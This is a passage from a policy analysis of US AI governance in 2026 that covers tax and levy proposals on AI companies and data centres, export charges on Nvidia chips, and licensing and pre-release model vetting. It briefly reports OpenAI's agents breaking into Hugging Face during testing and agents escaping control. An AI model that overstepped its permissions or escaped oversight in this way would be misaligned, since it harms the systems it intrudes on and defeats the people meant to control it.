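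The best argument for involving industry is that government can't allocate compute well without it. NAIRR would have far less to offer if its partners withdrew their machines. A legislator who wants chips to report their location needs a chip maker to tell them whether the chips can do so without creating new security problems. Companies also bring investment. A data centre can pay property tax equal to about a third of a rural county's budget, according to an academic quoted by Bloomberg Government. A study commissioned by the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, found that data centres in Texas generated $3.2 billion in other state and local taxes in 2024. Georgia's exemption also has support from outside the companies, because construction unions have defended it for the sake of jobs.

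The same dependence makes companies' claims hard to check. Nvidia and other firms had said that tracking the location of chips was untested and might not be technically feasible. Days before Huang testified to the Senate in December 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas customers to use its own software, which can track where processors are. Nvidia may have solved a real technical problem in the meantime, but legislators who relied on the earlier statement would have dropped a requirement that the company could later meet, at least in part.

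It can be hard to separate chip-equipment makers' expertise from their self-interest. An earlier version of the Match Act would have barred companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the later version lets them do so with American permission. The companies may have had a sound technical case for this change, but they will also keep earning money from the work.

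The problem with subsidies is mostly that states have failed to check whether data centres meet the requirements. Texas auditors had reviewed only 20 of the 138 certified data centres by July 2026, and six of the 20 did not meet them. The $3.2 billion in other taxes also overstates the industry's case if, as in Georgia, companies would have built many of the data centres without an exemption and paid those taxes anyway. States can reasonably ask companies what they need, but they could give refunds, as Pennsylvania did until 2021, and check that each company had created the jobs before paying.

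## What happens to proposals for levies and public stakes?

Ending a state tax exemption makes data centres pay what other businesses already pay, whereas a levy charges AI companies or their suppliers something extra. Between June and August 2026, members of Congress introduced three bills to create federal levies, and Democratic staff of the Senate Finance Committee outlined a fourth. None has become law. Virginia passed a levy in June, and comparing it with the federal proposals provides some of the best evidence on why levies fail.

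### What governments could tax

The longest list of options is in *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group. Ramzanali sorts 34 taxes and charges into six groups by what the government would tax, and names who would send the money to the government in each, though a company may recover the cost from its customers. He also spoke in favor of one of the federal bills when its sponsors launched it, so he is not a neutral observer.

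| What is taxed | Who pays | Examples and their status |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Operators, owners, investors, cloud providers | Electricity tax: state law in Virginia, federal and Californian bills. Tax on receipts: federal white paper |
| Chips | Data-centre operators, importers and exporters | Federal tariff on some chips bound for China: adopted in January 2026 |
| Data | Model makers, platforms, data brokers | Options include a tax on data brokers |
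| AI companies and products | AI companies and the businesses that use them | Token tax and public stakes: federal bills |
| Automation | Employers | Options include robot taxes and layoff taxes |
| Income and wealth in general | Businesses, investors, the wealthy and their heirs | Options include higher taxes on capital gains and wealth |

Some of these taxes are older than frontier AI. Chicago already taxes cloud computing, and Britain and France tax the digital services of large platforms. Cities have fewer options than states because some cities need the state's permission to create a tax.

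A windfall tax, which takes an extra share of unusually high profits, would currently collect nothing from some of the best-known developers. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. The profits are at companies that sell the infrastructure, such as Nvidia and Microsoft. He counts $75 billion in federal tax breaks for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia in 2025.

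This is one reason legislators have looked for something other than profit to tax. A compute tax would charge for the processing used to train or run a model. But chips, data centres and developers are often in different countries, and National Law Review notes that it is unclear where a government should impose the tax, and that developers might move the work somewhere cheaper. Tokens are easier to count, because developers already bill for them. But a fixed charge per token could tax the same work at different rates. If one model needs 1,000 tokens for a task and another needs 3,000, the tax on the second would be three times as high.

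### A token tax that rises with unemployment

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and two colleagues introduced a token tax on 6 August 2026. The House referred it to the Education and Workforce Committee and the Ways and Means Committee, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). The tax would apply to companies that develop, modify or sell access to large foundation models, with exemptions for some research and non-profit uses.

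According to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the bill-tracking service PRIA, a company would pay the higher of two amounts. One is 2 per cent of the market value of all the tokens it processed, and the other is 3 per cent of what it earned from AI services, including certain dealings with related companies. Both rates would go up if unemployment rose above 5 per cent, on a measure that includes people who have given up looking for work.

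Suppose a developer processes 200 trillion tokens a year for paying customers at an average price of $4 per million, which earns it $800 million. Three per cent of its revenue is $24 million and 2 per cent of the value of its tokens is $16 million, so it owes the larger amount, $24 million. The revenue figure is always larger if the developer sells every token at the market price. Now suppose it also processes 300 trillion tokens for free users of its chatbot, and officials value these at $4 per million too. All its tokens are then worth $2 billion, and it owes 2 per cent of that, or $40 million. A developer with many free users could therefore owe much more than 3 per cent of its revenue.

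In an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, Casar gave a different reason for the double calculation, saying it would stop companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token. In an earlier op-ed, he had wanted to measure tokens and computing power together.

The developer in the example could try to pass the $24 million on to its customers. A supermarket chain that bought a trillion tokens for $4 million would pay $120,000 more if the developer added the full 3 per cent to its prices. If the chain could easily switch to an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, the developer might have to absorb the tax. Its investors would then bear most of the cost, or its staff would through lower pay. Michel (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, has warned that a different tax on revenue could take more than 100 per cent of a company's profit, and this one could too. If the developer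 made a profit of $20 million on its $800 million of sales, the tax would exceed that profit by $4 million.

The bill tries to discourage companies from switching to open-weight models. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) explains that a company running such a model would pay the tax itself if it used the model to cut workforce costs. Tax officials would then have to determine why the company had adopted the model, which is much harder than checking an invoice.

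All the revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would make grants to create full-time jobs in fields such as child care, housing and infrastructure. Two large public-sector unions, the American Federation of Teachers and AFSCME, back the bill. Their support fits Wilson's theory, but they haven't yet had to defend the grants, because the bill hasn't come to a vote.

### Half of the company, paid in shares

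U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would collect its tax in stock rather than cash. Each company would issue enough new shares for the government to own 50 per cent of it. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and an investor's 10 per cent stake would fall to 5 per cent.

The bill would tax any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, AI hardware, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. That is much broader than the tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes. Nvidia and Amazon would owe the tax, and so might a software company that only resold another company's model. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business.

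Sanders presents the tax as a one-time payment, but a company would also have to issue a share to the government for every share it later issued to an investor or employee. This would make it permanently more expensive for a developer to raise money or pay staff in stock.

The shares would go into a fund run by seven commissioners, whom the president would nominate from lists supplied by congressional leaders. The commissioners would vote the shares and choose directors, who could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit. The tax is therefore also a way to control companies' conduct. A commission with half the votes could block many decisions, though it would need other shareholders' support to pass its own.

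Each year, Congress could spend up to 5 per cent of the fund's value on payments to the public and on services such as health care. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, which would allow $350 billion in spending in the first year, enough for more than $1,000 a person. But the estimate uses current share prices, which the tax could reduce. The bill also bars payments that would require the fund to sell its shares, so most of the $350 billion would probably have to come from dividends, which companies without profits can hardly pay.

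The bill addresses one form of structural power, the threat to leave. A company that moved its legal home abroad would generally still owe the tax if its old shareholders kept most of the stock. It would also owe the tax if its managers stayed mainly in the United States, along with much of its business, though a new company could still start elsewhere.

Sanders introduced the bill on 18 June 2026. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) shows that it went to committee that day and has not advanced since. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. But President Trump has shown interest in a related idea. He had already taken government stakes in other companies and mused about AI firms "giving back something to the public", according to Chalfant (2026) in *Debatable*.

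Chalfant also reported senators' objections. Angus King, an independent, said the government would have a conflict of interest when it regulated companies it partly owned. Tim Kaine, a Democrat, worried that firms without a government stake would expect to lose federal contracts. Josh Hawley, a Republican, disliked the idea of "big government owning Big Tech" but was more open to a sovereign wealth fund. Senators could hold any of these views without having met a lobbyist, so their doubts about the bill are weak evidence of industry influence.

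### Charging data centres for electricity

Virginia's simpler levy, the Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), charges data-centre operators 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour used from July 2026 to June 2028. Wingfield (2026), in *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*, calls it the first of its kind.

Virginia may keep only $600 million a year from the tax, and it refunds the rest to operators in proportion to what they paid, according to BDO's *Virginia Enacts Unprecedented Electricity Consumption Tax on Data Centers*. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, the industry reaches that limit at about 55 billion kilowatt-hours. If data centres used 70 billion, they would pay $770 million and get $170 million back, so the effective rate would fall below 0.9 cents. After refunds, the industry pays no more than $600 million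 a year, however many data centres open. This cap benefits the industry and could be the result of lobbying, but legislators may also have chosen the amount their budget needed.

The tax settled the budget dispute over Virginia's sales-tax exemption for data centres. The House and Governor Abigail Spanberger had resisted the Senate's plan to repeal the exemption because they wanted to honour existing agreements, according to WTOP's *Virginia House, Senate approve budget just days before potential partial government shutdown* (2026). Two weeks before the deadline, senators suggested a fee on data centres' diesel generators instead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026). Bloomberg Law put the exemption's value at nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, while Bloomberg Government put it at $1.6 billion for the latest fiscal year. By either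 figure, data centres still gain far more from the exemption than they pay in the new tax.

Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, proposed a very similar federal tax in August. Her bill, the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would charge data centres with a capacity above 1 megawatt 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Techstrong IT calculates that a 100-megawatt site running constantly would owe $8.76 million a year, and reports an estimate from Salinas's office that the tax would raise $1.76 billion. Five funds would share the money equally: land and water conservation, housing, hazardous-waste clean-up, highways and loan guarantees for energy projects. This division looks like the logrolling that Lowi associated with distributive policy. The bill is with three House committees.

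California's SB 1168 had a higher threshold, 20 megawatts, and a narrower purpose. According to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *Data centers* (2026), the version a committee heard in April 2026 would have taxed data centres' electricity and gas to pay for wildfire costs that utilities generally include in their rates. Ordinary customers, who pay those rates, would have had an obvious reason to support it.

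Taxing what a data centre earns is more complicated. *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), a white paper by the Senate Finance Committee's Democratic staff for Senator Ron Wyden, recommends a tax on operators' gross receipts at "a low single-digit rate". But a company that runs its own models in its own data centre has no receipts from it. For the largest operators and customers, the staff would therefore add a profit margin to the data centre's annual costs and tax the total if it exceeded the actual receipts. If a site cost $1 billion a year and the margin was 10 per cent, a 2 per cent tax would come to $22 million. Large operators would lobby whoever set the margin.

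Wyden would also exempt equipment from before 2024 for most operators, but not for the largest. If such equipment made up a fifth of a site's assets by original cost, the exemption would cut the tax by a fifth. This would protect older companies that qualify from part of the tax.

### What developers have offered

The findings of Sanders's bill state that industry leaders support an AI sovereign wealth fund, and quote OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk. The OpenAI and Anthropic quotations are about a fund, but Musk suggested that the federal government send people cheques. Osmonbekov reports that OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond when Fortune asked whether they supported the proposed taxes or public ownership.

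A developer could sincerely support a fund and still oppose a 50 per cent tax, because a government can get the fund's shares in several ways. If it used taxpayers' money to buy $10 billion of stock from the developer at the market price, the developer would have $10 billion more to spend on chips. If it took the same shares as a tax, the existing shareholders would bear the whole cost.

| Who made the proposal | What they proposed | Who would pay |
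|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A public wealth fund that gives every citizen a stake | The quoted passage names no payer |
| Anthropic | A national sovereign wealth fund with stakes in AI | The quoted passage names no payer |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | A 3 per cent tax on AI revenue | Developers, or their customers through higher prices |
| Elon Musk, owner of xAI | A "universal" high income, paid by federal cheque, in response to unemployment caused by AI | The federal government, and so taxpayers or lenders |
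| Gabriel Weinberg, founder of DuckDuckGo | A 10 per cent token tax | Businesses that use AI, including his own |

Amodei has come closest to endorsing a charge on companies like his own. In January 2026 he wrote that extreme inequality would justify "a more robust tax policy", and warned billionaires that if they didn't support a good version, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob", according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). He may be starting to push for a tax, or trying to ensure that any tax is mild. The token bill's base rate on revenue is the 3 per cent he suggested, so a refusal to support it would help show which he wants.

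Developers' forecasts have also helped put taxes on the agenda, whether or not the developers wanted that. Casar's announcement cites Amodei's prediction that AI could bring unemployment at levels not seen since the Great Depression. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2026 that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely. If legislators believe Altman, they have less reason to pass a tax that depends on mass unemployment.

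Bill Gates, who no longer runs Microsoft and does not speak for it, has called for taxes on tokens and robots. The Real Estate Roundtable, a property trade group, warned its members that Wyden's plan would effectively keep investors from using tax-favoured property trusts to fund new data centres (Real Estate Roundtable's *Roundtable Weekly*). Research groups have written much of the published criticism. For example, the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* argued that government directors would have perverse incentives.

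### Paying for permission to export

Nvidia has accepted a charge much higher than any of the proposed taxes on revenue. In August 2025, it and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for export licences. The legal basis was doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 2018 law forbids the government from charging a fee to consider an export licence. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had published no regulation to put the arrangement into effect.

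The 25 per cent charge on Nvidia's H200 chip, which began in January 2026, has a firmer legal basis. It is a tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports for national security reasons. Most of Nvidia's advanced chips are made in Taiwan, but the testing requirement routes the H200s through the United States on their way to China, so the government can tax them as imports. This has nearly the same economic effect as an export tax, which the Constitution forbids.

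The tariff would have raised $600 million, as much as Virginia may keep in a year, if it had applied to the full $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to October 2026. The true amount may be lower because customs officials charge tariffs on the declared import value. The revenue also depends on continued sales, and Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping the chips.

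Nvidia didn't fight this charge as it fought the GAIN AI Act because the alternative was a ban on sales. Suppose a batch of chips costs $40 million to make and sells in China for $100 million. Nvidia earns nothing from the batch under a ban and $35 million with a 25 per cent payment. If it could already sell the chips freely, the same payment would cut its profit from $60 million to $35 million, and it would have a strong reason to lobby against the charge.

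Virginia's data centres were in a similar position, because they kept an exemption that the Senate wanted to end. In both cases, the government first threatened or withheld something valuable. None of the federal bills offers companies anything in return, and adding a benefit would be one way to make such a levy acceptable. But a government that earns money from each chip sold to China has a financial reason to approve even dangerous sales, which is the same conflict of interest that King saw in public stakes.

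### Why so few levies pass

The federal levy proposals have not fared unusually badly for AI bills. Roll Call reported in June that lawmakers had introduced dozens of AI bills in this Congress and that they were gaining little momentum. Most of the levy proposals are also only a few months old, though any that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in January 2027 will lapse. Their lack of progress so far is therefore not entirely because they are taxes.

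Industry opposition explains some of what happened in Virginia. Technology companies had protected their exemption by threatening to build elsewhere, according to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*. By 2026, that threat had become less credible because other states were considering restrictions or moratoriums. Senate Democrats bet that they could ask for more, and the levy followed. This is what one would expect if structural power had been holding taxes back, but public anger at data centres had also grown over the same period, and either the weaker threat or the anger could have emboldened the senators.

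In Congress, industry pressure is harder to distinguish from a general dislike of taxes. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, told Roll Call that if you tax AI, "you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere". He may have heard this from companies or may believe it about taxes in general, but either way, a company that benefits from his view doesn't have to lobby him.

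General opposition to taxes does not seem to come from voters. Ramzanali cites a poll in which 64 per cent of voters in closely contested states supported new taxes on AI and large technology companies. In another, 69 per cent of working-class voters wanted to tax corporations "that replace workers with AI", though that poll is from an advocacy group and its wording invites agreement. Legislators are more divided, largely by party. The sponsors of the three levy bills are Democrats or, in Sanders's case, an independent allied with them. Hawley, a Republican, is an exception who called the push to tax AI companies "not bad".

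Some of the proposals have serious design problems. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who heads the American Action Forum, asks how officials would identify one token or one robot. Gordon and Patel say in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that legislators are choosing a tax before deciding what it is for. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Gordon and Patel also expect a tax on AI to do far less than its supporters hope.

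In *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, Choi and Connell (2026) extend an economic model of automation and argue that any fixed policy is too fragile, because nobody knows whether AI will replace workers or make them more productive. Casar's variable rate partly addresses this problem, but it rises with unemployment from any cause, so a banking crisis would raise the tax on AI companies even if AI had eliminated no jobs.

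Design can't be the whole explanation. Salinas's bill taxes nearly the same thing as Virginia's law, at nearly the same rate, and both rely on a meter to measure it. Virginia's tax became law within weeks, but Salinas's bill has not left committee. Virginia had a budget deadline, a governor who took part in the negotiations and an exemption to bargain with, while Salinas had none of these. The governor's role fits Lowi's observation that redistributive measures rarely pass without an active executive.

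Design problems are also hard to separate from opposition. Holtz-Eakin's organisation opposes government stakes in AI companies, and an opponent of a tax has good reason to emphasise its flaws. Legislators also tend to solve design problems only once a bill has a chance of passing, as Virginia's did when they moved from a fee on generators to a tax on electricity. If a Congress friendlier to taxes still refused to pass Salinas's simple bill, industry opposition would be a more likely explanation, particularly if lobbying records showed that companies had worked against it.

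It is too early to tell from the token tax whether Lowi or Wilson is right about how far opposition would spread beyond the developers. No committee has taken up the bill, so a supermarket chain facing an extra $120,000 has little reason to take a position on it.

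## What happens to proposals for licensing and approval before release?

A regulator that refuses a licence can stop a developer from selling a model at all, whereas a levy takes part of what the developer earns from it. No American law requires a licence for a frontier model, but the idea has twice been prominent in federal policy debates. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive recommended it to the Senate, and in May 2026 the White House considered requiring developers to get clearance before releasing new models. Neither proposal led to a licensing requirement, and developers were divided over both.

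### The regulator's veto

Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote the strict test for capture, and Carson Ezell examined approval before release in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). The title refers to the US Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new medicines before companies can sell them. The paper defines approval regulation as required experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results.

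A drug company tests a new medicine in the laboratory and on animals, gets permission to try it on people, and usually runs three phases of trials. It then sends the FDA the results, manufacturing details and the proposed label. Officials can approve the drug or turn it down and explain what further evidence they would need. The company can't sell the drug until they approve it. Under a similar system for AI, a developer would submit a model with the results of tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the regulator might repeat some of the tests.

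The power to veto a release gives the regulator leverage even if the regulator rarely uses it. Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $50 million a month in profit. It would spend $10 million on an extra test if that brought approval a month sooner, so the regulator can get evidence without fining anybody. The veto also affects models the regulator never sees, because a developer has reason to abandon a model that it expects the regulator to reject.

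But the company has leverage too. It knows more about its product than the officials do, and the public may blame them for delaying a useful product. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviewers, and the agency has accepted target dates for its decisions. Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, so a deadline can weaken a regulator even when it keeps its full legal power to refuse approval.

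Carpenter and Ezell doubt that a simple copy of the FDA would suit frontier AI. A drug stays the same after its trial, but a developer can retrain a model after approval and customers can connect it to new tools, so officials would have to decide which changes need a new application. Drug trials estimate how often side effects occur, but nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some of the harms people fear from AI. Those harms may also affect people who never used the model. It may be unclear who should apply if one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells it. Carpenter and Ezell think better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could reduce some of these problems.

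Approval before release also cannot prevent harm that a model causes during testing, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the model repository Hugging Face in July 2026. A licence to train would come earlier, but the regulator would have to decide before there was a finished model to test.

### Why a company might want a licence

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. He thought an industry with enough political power would often rather control who can enter its market than receive a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that want a share of it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a new major airline to start since the board was created in 1938.

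The same logic applies to AI. If an application cost $20 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 per cent of it, while a start-up that had raised $40 million would spend half its money. But the larger developer's advantage depends on the threshold above which a model needs a licence. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, the start-up wouldn't need one, because it couldn't afford to train a model that large. One of Wei and colleagues' experts made a similar point about barriers to entry. The rivals most likely to suffer from a licence requirement are well-funded newcomers and companies that release their models for anyone to download.

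Bruce Yandle added a political explanation in his 1983 article on "bootleggers and Baptists". Laws in parts of the American South closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained a day without legal competition. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could state in public. The two groups never had to meet, and the Baptists could be sincere.

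Marc Andreessen, a founder of Andreessen Horowitz, applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" idea to AI in June 2023. In his version, the Baptists are people who fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to protect them from start-ups and open-source software. His firm invests in start-ups, so he had a financial interest of his own.

Stigler's and Yandle's theories predict how companies will act, so showing that a company would gain from licensing doesn't test either one. If Stigler is right, established developers should spend money and effort to get a licensing requirement passed. They should still support it when a draft covers their own products, and resist exemptions for smaller rivals. If Yandle is right, they should also stay on the same side as safety advocates once officials start writing the text.

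### What OpenAI asked for in 2023

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a developer that broke safety standards. He also recommended independent audits and said the rules shouldn't hold back smaller companies or open-source projects. IBM's representative at the same hearing opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI. That month, Microsoft published a plan that included licences for highly capable models. Google preferred to rely on existing agencies.

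In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published an outline for legislation. An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, praised the outline at a hearing a few days later. In 2025, the two senators introduced a bill that would bar companies from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in a federal testing programme, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. Congress has not enacted either proposal.

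Investors and developers of open models objected strongly to this kind of regulation. In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. Meta gave away its Llama models, and a licensing requirement threatens this practice more than it does a paid service. A company that runs its model on its own servers can monitor customers and withdraw the model if a regulator demands it, but a developer can do neither once people have downloaded the model. Meta therefore had as much at stake as the companies LeCun criticised.

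OpenAI later stopped supporting licensing. In March 2025, it asked the Trump administration for a voluntary partnership with the federal government and relief from state laws. Two months later, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. Anthropic had meanwhile argued for targeted rules that would make developers publish and follow safety policies, and by then it was not asking for licensing either.

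Microsoft's praise for an outline that named GPT-4, its partner's model, is hard to reconcile with the prediction that all established developers would oppose a licence covering their current models. The record doesn't support Stigler's theory either. Cheap open models, including China's DeepSeek, had become stronger competitors by early 2025, so a company that wanted a barrier to competition should have become keener on licensing, but OpenAI moved away from it. OpenAI may have concluded that an American licence wouldn't stop Chinese models, or it may have adapted to a president who disliked regulation. Altman may also have meant what he said in 2023 and later changed his mind. His endorsement had carried little risk for OpenAI, because there was no bill that the company would have had to comply with.

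### Clearance before release

The idea of requiring approval before release came back because of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Anthropic limited its release in April 2026, and federal officials were alarmed. By early May, the White House was considering an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models, according to a New York Times report relayed in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Executives and officials would design the process together. One option was a formal government review, but some officials wanted the government only to see new models first, with no power to block them.

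An early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, publicly compared the plan to the FDA's review of drugs. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then wrote on social media that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

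On 5 May, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test models before release. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often give it versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can see what the models can do. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with CAISI since 2024, had renegotiated their agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. No statute gives CAISI a permanent legal basis, and its announcement mentions no power to delay a release.

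These agreements look like an attempt to prevent stricter rules, though their timing leaves some doubt. Sources at leading AI companies told Axios that the developers saw a need to work with the government to avoid harsher measures. But the agreements came one day after the first reports of mandatory review, and the companies can hardly have negotiated them in a day. White House officials had briefed Google the previous week, but Axios does not list Microsoft or xAI among the companies briefed. The agreements probably made a voluntary system easier to choose, whatever the companies intended.

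By 20 May, the mandatory requirement was gone. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes in detail a leaked draft of the order, which asked developers to volunteer their models. The draft also included a sentence stating that the order did not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The move to voluntary review was the most important change of the year, but there is very little evidence about what caused it, and none of these accounts identifies who removed the requirement. Industry pressure is plausible, since the companies had seen the early plans, but Wiles's rebuke suggests that the president's staff would have resisted a licence anyway.

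The government was already exercising a kind of veto. The White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, according to press reports that Kahn cites, but it did not apply the same scrutiny when OpenAI expanded access to GPT-5.5, a model of nearly the same ability. In June, it used export controls to halt the spread of another Anthropic model, Fable. Anthropic faced the restrictions of a licence without a published standard to meet or a deadline for the decision. By Hall and Nelson's reasoning, Anthropic's rivals had little reason to help it.

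### The order Trump cancelled and then signed

The White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the voluntary order on 21 May. About three hours before the ceremony, with some executives already on their way, the White House cancelled it. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and feared it would get in the way of America's lead over China.

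David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March, had telephoned the president that morning. Earlier in the week, Sacks had attended briefings on the order and reportedly indicated that he wouldn't oppose it. He now argued that voluntary vetting would amount to licensing in practice and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory, according to a Politico story that Kahn cites. Kellow's point about framing applies here too, because Sacks persuaded Trump to see a voluntary scheme as an early form of licensing even though the draft's text ruled licensing out to prevent that reading.

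Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) puts their conversations between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, before the cancellation. Another press account puts them on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had announced the cancellation. If that account is right, they may have helped keep the order unsigned but can't have caused the cancellation. Semafor reports that the push worked because Musk and others could appeal to sympathetic officials in the vice president's office and at the National Economic Council, which Hassett himself directed.

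There is good evidence that Sacks changed the timing. The White House had finished the text and sent the invitations, and Trump cancelled within hours of the call. It's harder to say what Trump would have done without the call. One of Axios' sources said the main reason was Trump's own dislike of regulation. Sacks is also hard to classify as "industry", because he invests in technology companies but had until recently worked for the president.

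Anthropic and OpenAI had both supported the order, while Meta and xAI, which were trying to catch up, did not want government vetting. The order would have been a poor barrier to entry, although this split seems to fit Stigler's theory well. It would have applied only to models with advanced cyber capabilities, so Anthropic and OpenAI would have faced the delay first, and Meta and xAI could have released weaker models without waiting. Anthropic and OpenAI may instead have wanted predictable treatment. Anthropic had particular reason to, because the Pentagon had declared it a supply chain risk two months earlier.

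Safety advocates were on the same side as the two developers but wanted more. That week, more than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had urged him to have powerful models tested and approved before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against the dangers of AI, 87 per cent favoured letting the government block models that threatened national security. This alliance resembled the one Yandle described, but for 12 days it failed to secure even a voluntary order.

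Trump signed a revised version of the order in private on 2 June (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and works with officials to choose those partners. Some news reports wrongly described the 30 days as running up to public release.

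The rejected draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. By this measure, the cut to 30 days gave the critics 60 of the 76 days they wanted removed. The shorter period matters to testers because it reduces the number of models they have on hand at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent stretch in which companies released six models in three months. If all six had qualified, reviewers would have had about six models at any time with a 90-day period and about two with a 30-day period. But neither version legally required developers to give reviewers any time, so a developer can offer a week or nothing.

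Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the change a "minor win" for the technology industry and wrote that Sacks had "lost the war". Much of what companies had complained about remained in the signed order. For example, a technology industry source speaking to Axios had questioned why the Treasury would take a leading role in finding security flaws, and the order still put the Treasury in charge of setting up the clearinghouse for that work.

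Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the signed order. In CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute called it a step in the right direction but worried that the NSA's discretion would let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic. His objection applies more strongly to a mandatory licence, because a developer can decline a voluntary review by a hostile government.

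The administration finished the testing framework in early August and met companies to discuss it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the administration did not disclose the document, the measures testers would use or the starting date. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore can't compare the August text with what companies requested. Lowi expected that broad discretion would make politics private, but probably not as private as a secret framework with a classified threshold.

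### From OpenAI's request to the White House accord

On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules and said Congress should act before adjourning in December. It asked for common testing standards, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reports. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* calls this a reversal for a company that had resisted regulation. OpenAI said it now supported some California bills it had not previously endorsed because of a recent jump in AI capabilities, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. It was also under pressure from reports of its own agents escaping control, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which may have made a single national standard more attractive.

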